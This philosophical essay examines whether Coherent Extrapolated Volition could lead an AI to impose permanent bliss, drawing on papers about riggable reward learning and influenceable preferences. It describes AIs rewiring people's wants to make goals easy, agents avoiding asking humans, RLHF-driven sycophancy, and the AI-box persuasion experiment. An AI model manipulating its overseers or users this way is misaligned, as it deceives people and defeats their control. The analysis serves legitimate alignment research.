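Some people sincerely want permanent bliss, and giving it to them need not stop anyone else from living an ordinary life. These wishes are easier to satisfy together than those in Arbital's example, where two guests want different juices and the host can bring only one. In that case, the host should look for a juice both would like, and may have to toss a coin if there isn't one.

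The AI could give each person what their own extrapolated self wants. Readers suggested this to Yudkowsky because they feared a tyranny of the extrapolated majority. He thought it could make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point. Starting with a collective procedure leaves open the option of handing all decisions back to individuals. Under an individual procedure, nobody would have the power to change the rules for everyone, so any mistake the programmers made about who counts as an individual, or about how one person may affect another, would be permanent.

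Infants are his main example. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might turn it into a strange kind of super-infant. If the infant mostly wants warmth, milk and comfort, the result could look a lot like permanent bliss. An individual procedure might therefore protect infants from forced bliss less well than their parents would, even though it seems to be the natural protection against it.

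Yudkowsky admitted that, under his choice, extrapolated humanity could forbid volunteers to have what they want. He wrote that he might turn out to be among the 5% of people whose philosophies lead to pure libertarianism, and to have thrown away the one chance to free humanity. He had once opposed even the slightest interference without consent, but was no longer sure. Forethought likewise warns that under majority rule people may ban things that they do not especially value but a minority values highly. Ten determined volunteers could defeat sixty people who mildly favoured a ban, but not sixty who felt strongly, and many people might feel strongly about this.

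The AI could check whether a volunteer's wish for the electrode survives extrapolation, so a ban, if it passed, would not rest on a claim to know the volunteers' minds better than they do. If the wish doesn't survive, the volunteer is like Fred asking for box A, and refusing them imposes little on them. If it does, the majority would have to justify the ban by its own objections to bliss or by the effects on other people, such as the volunteer's children.

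People who volunteered for permanent bliss would be easy to satisfy if the AI divided up resources. Each would need a body or a computer, a little power, and protection. If 1% of people wanted this and received 1% of all resources, they would have far more than they could use. They could trade nearly all of their share for a guarantee that nobody would disconnect them.

Hedonists who want as much pleasure as possible, wherever it occurs, are harder to satisfy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could help even with them. In one of their examples, most people want a common-sense utopia and are content with the Milky Way, while a smaller group of utilitarians takes all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want. In another example, one side cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, and they agree to create beings with a great deal of both.

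A strict hedonist would find the second deal less attractive, because wisdom takes up resources that could have produced more pleasure. The first deal works only if most people do not mind what happens in distant galaxies. A commenter on the Arbital page pointed out that many people have preferences about the world as a whole, not only about their own lives, and that these preferences almost inevitably conflict because satisfying any of them takes resources.

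### What happens if nobody makes a deal

The terms of any deal depend on what each side can expect without one. In Bostrom's original version of the parliament, if the members can't agree, one of them is chosen at random to be dictator. Thomas Cederborg objected that this gives too much power to anyone whose aims are terrible for everyone else, and Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023.

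In his illustration, 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Suppose everyone else would create heaven. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, an ordinary person's prospects without a deal are:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Ordinary people would rather have nothing than take that chance. The 1% could therefore demand the entire future in return for not creating hell, and they would not be bluffing.

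Benevolent hedonists could have the same advantage without wishing harm on anyone. Suppose that 10% of people would put everyone in permanent bliss if they were dictator, and that the rest consider this nine times as bad as a good ordinary future is good. If a random person became dictator when talks failed, the expected value for someone who rejects bliss would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. That person should accept any offer worth more than 0, such as a small reserve for ordinary life in a universe full of hedonium. If the AI instead left people as they are when talks failed, the hedonists would have no such advantage. What happens without a deal could therefore matter more than the number of hedonists.

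Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should start the bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably notice this problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. The remark is worrying because this flaw was in one of the better-known proposals for combining people's values, and there may be other flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

### Doing without a single endpoint

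People have to bargain over one future only if one AI will decide it. *Positive Alignment*, a paper whose contributors include researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, instead proposes that many institutions and communities oversee AIs, and that the AIs help people flourish in ways people define for themselves. According to the paper, the ingredients of a good life are likely to vary with culture, personal development and circumstances, although large surveys find common elements, such as social connection.

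Users would decide how much guidance they want. One might choose an AI that only follows instructions, while another might authorize an AI to hold them to their long-term goals. *Positive Alignment* accepts that kind of guidance because the user has consented to it, but objects to experts choosing the goals on the user's behalf. Nobody would then need to find out whether people's extrapolated wishes agree about bliss, and no single authority could force it on everyone or ban it everywhere. The paper describes flourishing as more than pleasure, but a user who wanted only pleasure could presumably find an AI that would help.

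This seems a good way to handle disagreement among people who use AI assistants, but it is less clear how it would work with a superintelligence. It depends on power remaining divided, and Yudkowsky designed CEV for an AI that could overrule everybody. Dividing power would not protect everyone from bliss either. If a community chose permanent bliss for all its members, someone would still have to decide whether children born there could grow up and refuse it.

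## Whether an AI could steer the extrapolation toward wants that are easy to satisfy

An AI that tries to give people what they want can change their wants instead of changing the world. Muehlhauser and Helm's desire-satisfying AI rewires people to want only to lie on the ground. Putting people in permanent bliss would also work, because a person in bliss wants only for it to continue. The last premise of the argument that CEV protects people is that the AI cannot satisfy them by changing their wants, because it cannot change whose wants it consults.

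### An AI told to do what its programmer wants

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that a programmer manages to give an AI the goal "Do what I want". At first the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to get. Y is easy to make. The AI scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | The AI provides 20 of X | The AI provides 30 of Y |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
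| The programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

The scores are consistent with multiplying the amount of the wanted thing by 1 for a weak want and by 2 for a strong one. The AI gets no points in the table for leaving the programmer's mind alone. It can score 20 by working hard to get X, or 60 by making the programmer strongly want Y and then producing a lot of it. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable.

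The table counts satisfied wants, and it is possible to want something without liking it, as Berridge's rats did. The AI could give the programmer a craving for iron that brought no enjoyment. One reader commented that they wouldn't mind being blissed out by iron atoms, but satisfying the craving need not produce bliss. Wireheading is only one of many ways to score highly on this goal, and some of the others would be worse for people than pleasure maximization.

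Yudkowsky considers several patches and rejects them all:

- The programmers could cap the score, or tell the AI to ignore how strongly people want things. The AI would then still prefer wants that it is sure to satisfy. If every satisfied want scores 1 and the AI has a 90% chance of getting X, it expects 0.9. If it can make the programmer want iron instead, it expects almost exactly 1.
- They could forbid the AI to change the programmer. But talking to someone changes them, so the AI could no longer talk to the programmer at all.
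- They could forbid particular methods, such as drugs and surgery. The AI would then have a reason to look for a method that they had not thought of.

Two readers proposed better fixes. One suggested that the AI hold the programmer's wants fixed in its calculations and try to improve only the world. The other suggested defining people's values by facts from before the AI started running, and complained that Yudkowsky had called the problem unpatchable when it had a "fairly obvious easy fix".

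This criticism seems mostly right. If the AI uses a record of the programmer's earlier wants, the bottom row of the table no longer matters, because the recorded want is X and iron scores nothing. Yudkowsky's pessimism is justified for rules that leave the AI aiming at whatever the programmer wants at the time, but not for rules that change what the AI aims at, as his own solution does.

### Two calculators and a pill

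Yudkowsky explains the underlying mistake with two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", an ordinary calculator calculates 2 + 3, so only 5 is correct. The other calculates what it will display when someone presses those keys, so any answer it displays is correct, whether 5 or 700.

An AI that aims at whatever people end up wanting is like a calculator that counts anything it displays as the right answer. Yudkowsky thinks people are more like an ordinary calculator, which can display a wrong answer. We don't think a future is good just because the people in it want what they have. If we did, we would ask someone to give us wants that are easy to satisfy.

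A commenter objected that people already make their wants easier to satisfy when they study ascetic philosophies, and asked who would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Someone replied that these people change only the means to their ends. That is a good answer about the juice, since the person still wants to be healthy and enjoy their food. It is less convincing about an ascetic, who may give up ambition altogether, though the ascetic at least chooses to do so for reasons they already accept.

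Wants can also shrink without anyone choosing it. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, which are wants that adjust to what is available. In the fable, for example, the fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour. An AI could produce this effect without touching anybody's brain. If it made friendship very hard to find and bliss very easy, many people might stop wanting friends. An AI that consulted them afterwards would find them content.

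Suppose the ordinary calculator wanted an AI to answer its question but could not read its own circuits. The AI would have to examine the circuits to find the question, just as CEV would have an AI examine people's minds to find values they can't list. Telling the AI to answer whatever question the circuits encode would not work, because the AI could change the circuits to encode an easy one.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* states the standard as a rule that a pill can change what you think is right without changing what is right. A pill that would make you think it right to murder 12-year-olds would not be harmless on the grounds that the murders will be fine once you have taken it. Similarly, a pill that makes you see seven apples on a table does not add an apple to the six that are there.

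Arbital defines what is right for a person at a given moment as whatever results from extrapolating the mind they actually have at that moment. A pill that made you want to murder would therefore not make murder right, and when you imagine yourself after taking it, you are imagining someone who wants to do wrong.

An electrode works like the pill, so the rule gives a wireheaded Fred's approval no weight if the electrode produced it. An AI following the rule would therefore gain nothing by wireheading people before asking for their approval.

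Fixing the starting point of the extrapolation stops an AI from manufacturing a wish for bliss, but people could still have that wish on their own. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked about Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would bring her to value everyone's pleasure, and no argument would move her any further. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's starting point includes the way she responds to arguments as well as her present values, so her extrapolated volition might well be to maximize the sum of pleasure. If most people were like her, an AI could maximize pleasure by carrying out CEV perfectly, without first changing what anyone wants.

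### Computing CEV once or updating it

Whether CEV satisfies the pill rule depends on when the AI reads people's minds. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the AI should work out CEV once, from the people alive when it starts, or keep recalculating as people change. The reader imagined the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" reprogramming everyone to like murder, including the victims. An AI that had stored people's earlier values might reverse the reprogramming, while one that recalculated might create many new people to allow more murders. The reader could not tell from the 2004 paper which kind of AI Yudkowsky meant.

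The paper supports both readings. Yudkowsky bases the initial dynamic on the billions of humans "as they exist today". He also says that extrapolation has to start from a person's current self, without help from the volition it leads to. On this reading, nobody's later wants can justify the changes that produced them.

But Yudkowsky also expects CEV to change as humanity grows up and makes more decisions. He thinks it would gradually turn into direct voting, once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. By then the AI would have shaped the world in which those voters grew up. Yudkowsky saw that this was circular, because CEV looks ahead to a future that CEV itself will do much to create. He wrote that he was still working out an order of calculation that would prevent an infinite regress.

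In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai (2010) asks whose preferences an AI should count if it tries to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, and describes the drawbacks of each choice.

If the AI counts the wants of everyone who ever exists, it could kill everybody now alive and create new people who are easier to satisfy. Beings who always feel good and want nothing else would be an obvious choice.

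If the AI counts the people alive at the time of each decision, it has no such reason to replace them. But its goal then changes whenever someone is born or dies. The AI can foresee that its future self will serve a different population, which is worse by the standards of the people it serves today. Wei Dai argues that it would therefore rewrite itself to serve today's population forever. Mitchell Porter replies that only a badly programmed AI would do this, because serving whoever is alive at the time is a different goal from serving the people alive today, and an AI with the first goal has no need to switch to the second. Porter is right that the two goals differ, but programmers could easily write "current preferences" without noticing that the phrase is ambiguous.

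If the AI counts only the people alive at one fixed moment, its goal is stable. Wei Dai asked whether the whole future should depend on the preferences of people alive at an arbitrary time. One commenter said yes, and pointed out that many of those people care about future generations. But future people would then get only as much consideration as their ancestors chose to give them.

Counting every possible person does not help either. Wei Dai had mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's idea of taking into account people who might have existed but don't. A commenter noted that every possible set of preferences has an exact opposite, so giving them all equal weight makes them cancel out.

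A reader of *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* applied its dilemma to wireheading. The reader's friend, who used to take heroin, remembered failing out of school and wasting away, and that none of this had mattered as long as there was still heroin. The reader thought that if an AI follows people's wants as they change, a few rounds of changes could leave everyone wireheaded, but if it sticks to the wants of unaltered humans living today, nobody has room to grow.

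Another commenter was more hopeful about people who could edit their own wants. Bookshops sell many more books on resisting temptation than on learning to be satisfied with being fat or poor, so the commenter thought people might use this power to move away from wireheading. This seems a fair guess if people choose their own changes, but it doesn't apply if the AI chooses for them, which was also the commenter's main worry.

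Hal Finney wondered whether it would be so bad if an AI merely persuaded people that things are fine as they are, since there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. Wei Dai replied with a joke in which an AI finds that it isn't clever enough to persuade people, so it builds a more powerful one to advise it. The new AI modifies the old one to be perfectly satisfied with the world as it is. Both then shut down, leaving humanity where it started. The serious point is that an AI that can satisfy its goal by changing a standard may change its own standard.

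In his exchange with Ord, Yudkowsky treats a person's starting point as including a specification of how it should change. Fred makes moral progress if he changes through something he already accepts, such as a valid argument, but an AI that reprograms his brain harms him, and his new wants are no longer a guide to what is right. CEV could then start from people as they are today and let their extrapolated selves decide when later generations' wishes should take over. This would keep most of what is good about both options, since people could still grow and the victims of the Dark Lords could still get their old values back.

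This seems the best reading of CEV, but it would be hard to apply. Once a superintelligence runs much of the world, nearly everything it does will affect how people grow up, so in almost every case it would have to distinguish growth from its own interference. It would also have to use the standards of people who never lived in such a world.

### A formal version of the problem

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. An agent builds up a history *h* of its actions and observations, and its learning process uses *h* to assign each candidate reward function *R* a probability of being correct. They define two properties that such a process should have.

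A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function at the end, and unriggable otherwise.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent can only find out what those facts are. In symbols, where μ stands for a way the world might be:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*), summed over every μ

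The agent's actions can affect how much it knows about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

Their example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking is easy to succeed at and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings a reward of 1. Everything depends on what the parents would say:

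- If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the child cannot make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. The process is unriggable, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice still decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

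Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father and becoming a doctor. To have the easier goal, the child gives up reward under both goals. It gets 9 instead of a possible 10 under the banker goal, and 0 instead of a possible 1 under the doctor goal.

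An AI could treat bliss as the child treats banking. It might know that people will want bliss after one kind of conversation and full, varied lives after another, and that bliss is much easier to provide. If it has to satisfy whichever wish results, it has a reason to hold the first conversation, even if doing so wastes resources that people would value whichever wish they ended up with.

Even an unriggable process can let an agent steer toward goals that are easy to satisfy. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White and wants White to win, or plays as Black and wants Black to win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the goals but not the sides. Each goal is still 50% likely after a swap, so swapping doesn't count as rigging. But the agent makes the swap because it will then want its opponent to win, and losing on purpose is easy.

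Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent learned not to ask them. Until it asked, it gave "banker" half the weight, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. By the correct standard it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. This may be the most worrying result for CEV, because an AI that could predict that people would refuse bliss might score higher by its own measure if it never asked them.

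They propose making the goal depend on what would have happened without the agent, and they explain this with an envelope. If you tell an AI to maximize the reward described in an envelope that someone sealed an hour ago, the AI can't influence its goal. If you tell it to maximize whatever the envelope says in an hour, it can write its own message. But if the goal is what the envelope would have said in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on, tampering is useless. The AI can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that about what the envelope would otherwise have said.

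CEV could pass this test if the AI extrapolated people as they were before it started, or as they would have been without it. It would fail if the AI recalculated from people who had lived under its influence. For CEV to pass, people would have to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while it is running. CEV partly avoids this problem, because a rewrite chosen by today's extrapolated selves would also follow from fixed facts. The gradual move to direct voting would not follow from fixed facts, since the AI could influence the voters.

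### Which goals reward changing people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should maximize if people's preferences change and the AI can influence those changes. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's opinion at that moment, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and influencing him is the best policy over any period of three steps or more.

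They prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and never change back. An AI that maximizes moment-by-moment ratings and plans far enough ahead will change the person if the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the unchanged person ever could. Permanent bliss meets that condition about as well as anything could, and a superintelligence might plan billions of years ahead.

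Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals:

| Goal | Whose judgement counts | Does it reward changing people? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Often |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes, with hardly any limit |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Sometimes, and it can also lock their first preferences in |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Sometimes |
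| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | No, but the AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Sometimes, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A standard that the designers consider correct | Sometimes |
| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become, each comparing the result with no AI at all | Only if all of them approve, which often leaves nothing to do |

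They list CEV as an example of privileged reward. Such a fixed standard can still reward changing people, as their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

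This objection to CEV is weaker than it looks. Carroll and colleagues say an AI influences a person's preferences whenever they develop differently than they would have without the AI, and some of those differences are welcome. For example, an AI that helped Fred lose his hatred would be influencing him in their sense, but he wants to lose it. In Yudkowsky's table, the danger was that the AI gained by making people easier to please, and a fixed standard removes that gain. CEV should also handle Derek better than a simple record of his ambitions would, because a Derek who knew more would know how he would feel about the life of a poet.

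The model also leaves out two things that CEV relies on. It includes only states of mind that a person could really reach, whereas an extrapolated self may be someone nobody could become in practice. It also cannot directly represent people's preferences about how their own preferences change. The comparison is a good warning about fixed standards in general, but it was not designed to test CEV.

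The most cautious goal in the table, ParetoUD, would rule out forced bliss, since people as they are now would veto it. But every self a person might become has the same veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce. For example, if an AI could turn Fred into someone who hated medicine, that possible self could stop the AI from curing Fred as he is now.

### Chatbots that please the people who rate them

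Existing AI systems have a mild version of this incentive. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A model can therefore get better ratings by influencing the person who judges it, for example through flattery, an air of authority or leaving out awkward information. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, which other researchers had already documented.

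Clickbait is an older example. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead will offer it because people click on it. But clickbait also lowers their trust in later recommendations, which is partly why YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead. Longer planning, however, gives a system time to benefit from changing its users' tastes, so no planning horizon is safe in every case.

These cases show that ordinary training can reward an AI for influencing the person who judges its answers, even if nobody intends it to. They are weaker evidence about whether AI systems change what people deeply care about, since someone who gives a flattering answer a high rating may have the same values a minute later. They also provide no direct evidence about extrapolated selves, which no chatbot consults. An extrapolated self should be harder to flatter, because it would know what the AI was doing.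 But the AI would control everything the extrapolated self learned, which is far more power than any chatbot has over its users.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should not aim at preferences, because preferences change too much with time and context to guide a general-purpose assistant. They would have it follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Such standards could forbid an assistant to make people's wants easier to satisfy, even if those people were grateful afterwards. Like the plan in *Positive Alignment*, this approach suits assistants better than a superintelligence, and people would still have to agree on the standards before an AI had influenced them.

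### Arguments and other things that change minds

Even if the programmers get all this right, and the AI extrapolates only from people as they were before it started, it still has to decide what to tell their extrapolated selves, and in what order. Since the order may affect what a person ends up wanting, a superintelligence that could choose the order might lead people to want almost anything.

Ord suggested that the AI consider what people would want if they had heard all the relevant arguments. Yudkowsky replied that "relevant" already assumes a distinction between influences we approve of and influences we don't. He approves of learning a new fact, for example, but not of someone giving him a drug. A commenter pointed out that he would presumably also distrust an AI that persuaded him using only new facts. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and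 would not trust others to tell him the truth.

Yudkowsky's own experiments lend some support to his caution. Another commenter recalled that he had played an AI confined to a box and persuaded two people to let him out, though both had been adamant that they would not. A superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive, and it could rehearse every conversation as many times as needed.

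Yudkowsky's main idea was to stop the AI from choosing the order of the arguments. The AI would try every way of presenting them and compare the results to see how far they agree. This would help a great deal, because the outcome would depend on facts about people's minds, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires, rather than on which presentation the AI prefers.

Someone still has to decide which influences the extrapolation should include. A commenter asked whether hitting a person with an iron rod counts as an argument. Arbital gives the example of a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain of anyone who sees it. If the AI included everything that changes minds, such patterns would count alongside the best moral philosophy. Arbital therefore proposes that the extrapolation use conditions people would themselves endorse for telling valid arguments from "arguments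 that merely change our minds".

It matters which version of a person sets those conditions, because people who have already seen the spirals may say that spirals are fine. Yudkowsky insisted that the calculation follow a definite order, with nothing used before it is defined. If extrapolated volition is defined only by its own output, the calculation either never ends or can produce any answer, like the calculator that is always right. So the first filter has to come from people as they are now, or from the programmers, and later filters can only build on it.

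A filter of this kind would probably exclude cravings and admit Sidgwick's arguments. The experience of bliss itself is still hard to classify. One person might regard it as evidence, and another as something that changes what people want without giving them a reason, as a brain injury can. If people today can't agree on which it is, the programmers may end up deciding without meaning to.

### Searching for a definition of "want"

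The AI, or its programmers, could also influence the result by changing what counts as wanting something. If extrapolated people do not agree under one definition, they might under another. Yudkowsky thinks it is acceptable, though dangerous, to try more than one plausible definition in the hope of finding agreement. He sets these limits on the search:

- It looks only for agreement and has no other requirement.
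- It covers a small number of possibilities.
- It stops at a definition that is good enough and does not look for the one that produces the most agreement.
- The definition itself must not force people to agree when they don't.
- A Last Judge looks at the result and checks that it makes sense.

The rule he would tolerate, which extrapolates people until their medium-distance wishes agree, fits these limits. If it fails, the AI tries only one other order of evaluation before giving up.

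Keeping the search small matters because a large search will eventually find agreement that comes from the definition rather than from the people. Suppose one definition in a hundred makes everybody agree on bliss, perhaps because it informs all the extrapolated selves by putting them in bliss. Someone who tries three definitions at random has about a 3% chance of finding one of these, while someone who tries a thousand is almost certain to. An AI that searched for the greatest possible agreement would tend to choose such definitions, because wanting only bliss would make people more unanimous than almost anything else would.

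The limits are therefore useful, but the rule of looking only for agreement is doubtful. It keeps programmers from searching for a future they like, but it also means that nothing in the search itself counts against an agreement people reached by losing most of what they cared about. Letting the distance of extrapolation vary has a similar weakness. Extrapolated selves in bliss have no motive to leave it, so a rule that keeps extrapolating people until they agree may stop once they are all in bliss.

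Counting the things each extrapolated self still cares about would help to detect such steering, but it would add the kind of requirement that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. Under his limits, the Last Judge has to detect it by looking only at the result. The Judge could make a better decision if the programmers also explained how far the AI had to extrapolate people before they agreed, and how many definitions failed before one succeeded.
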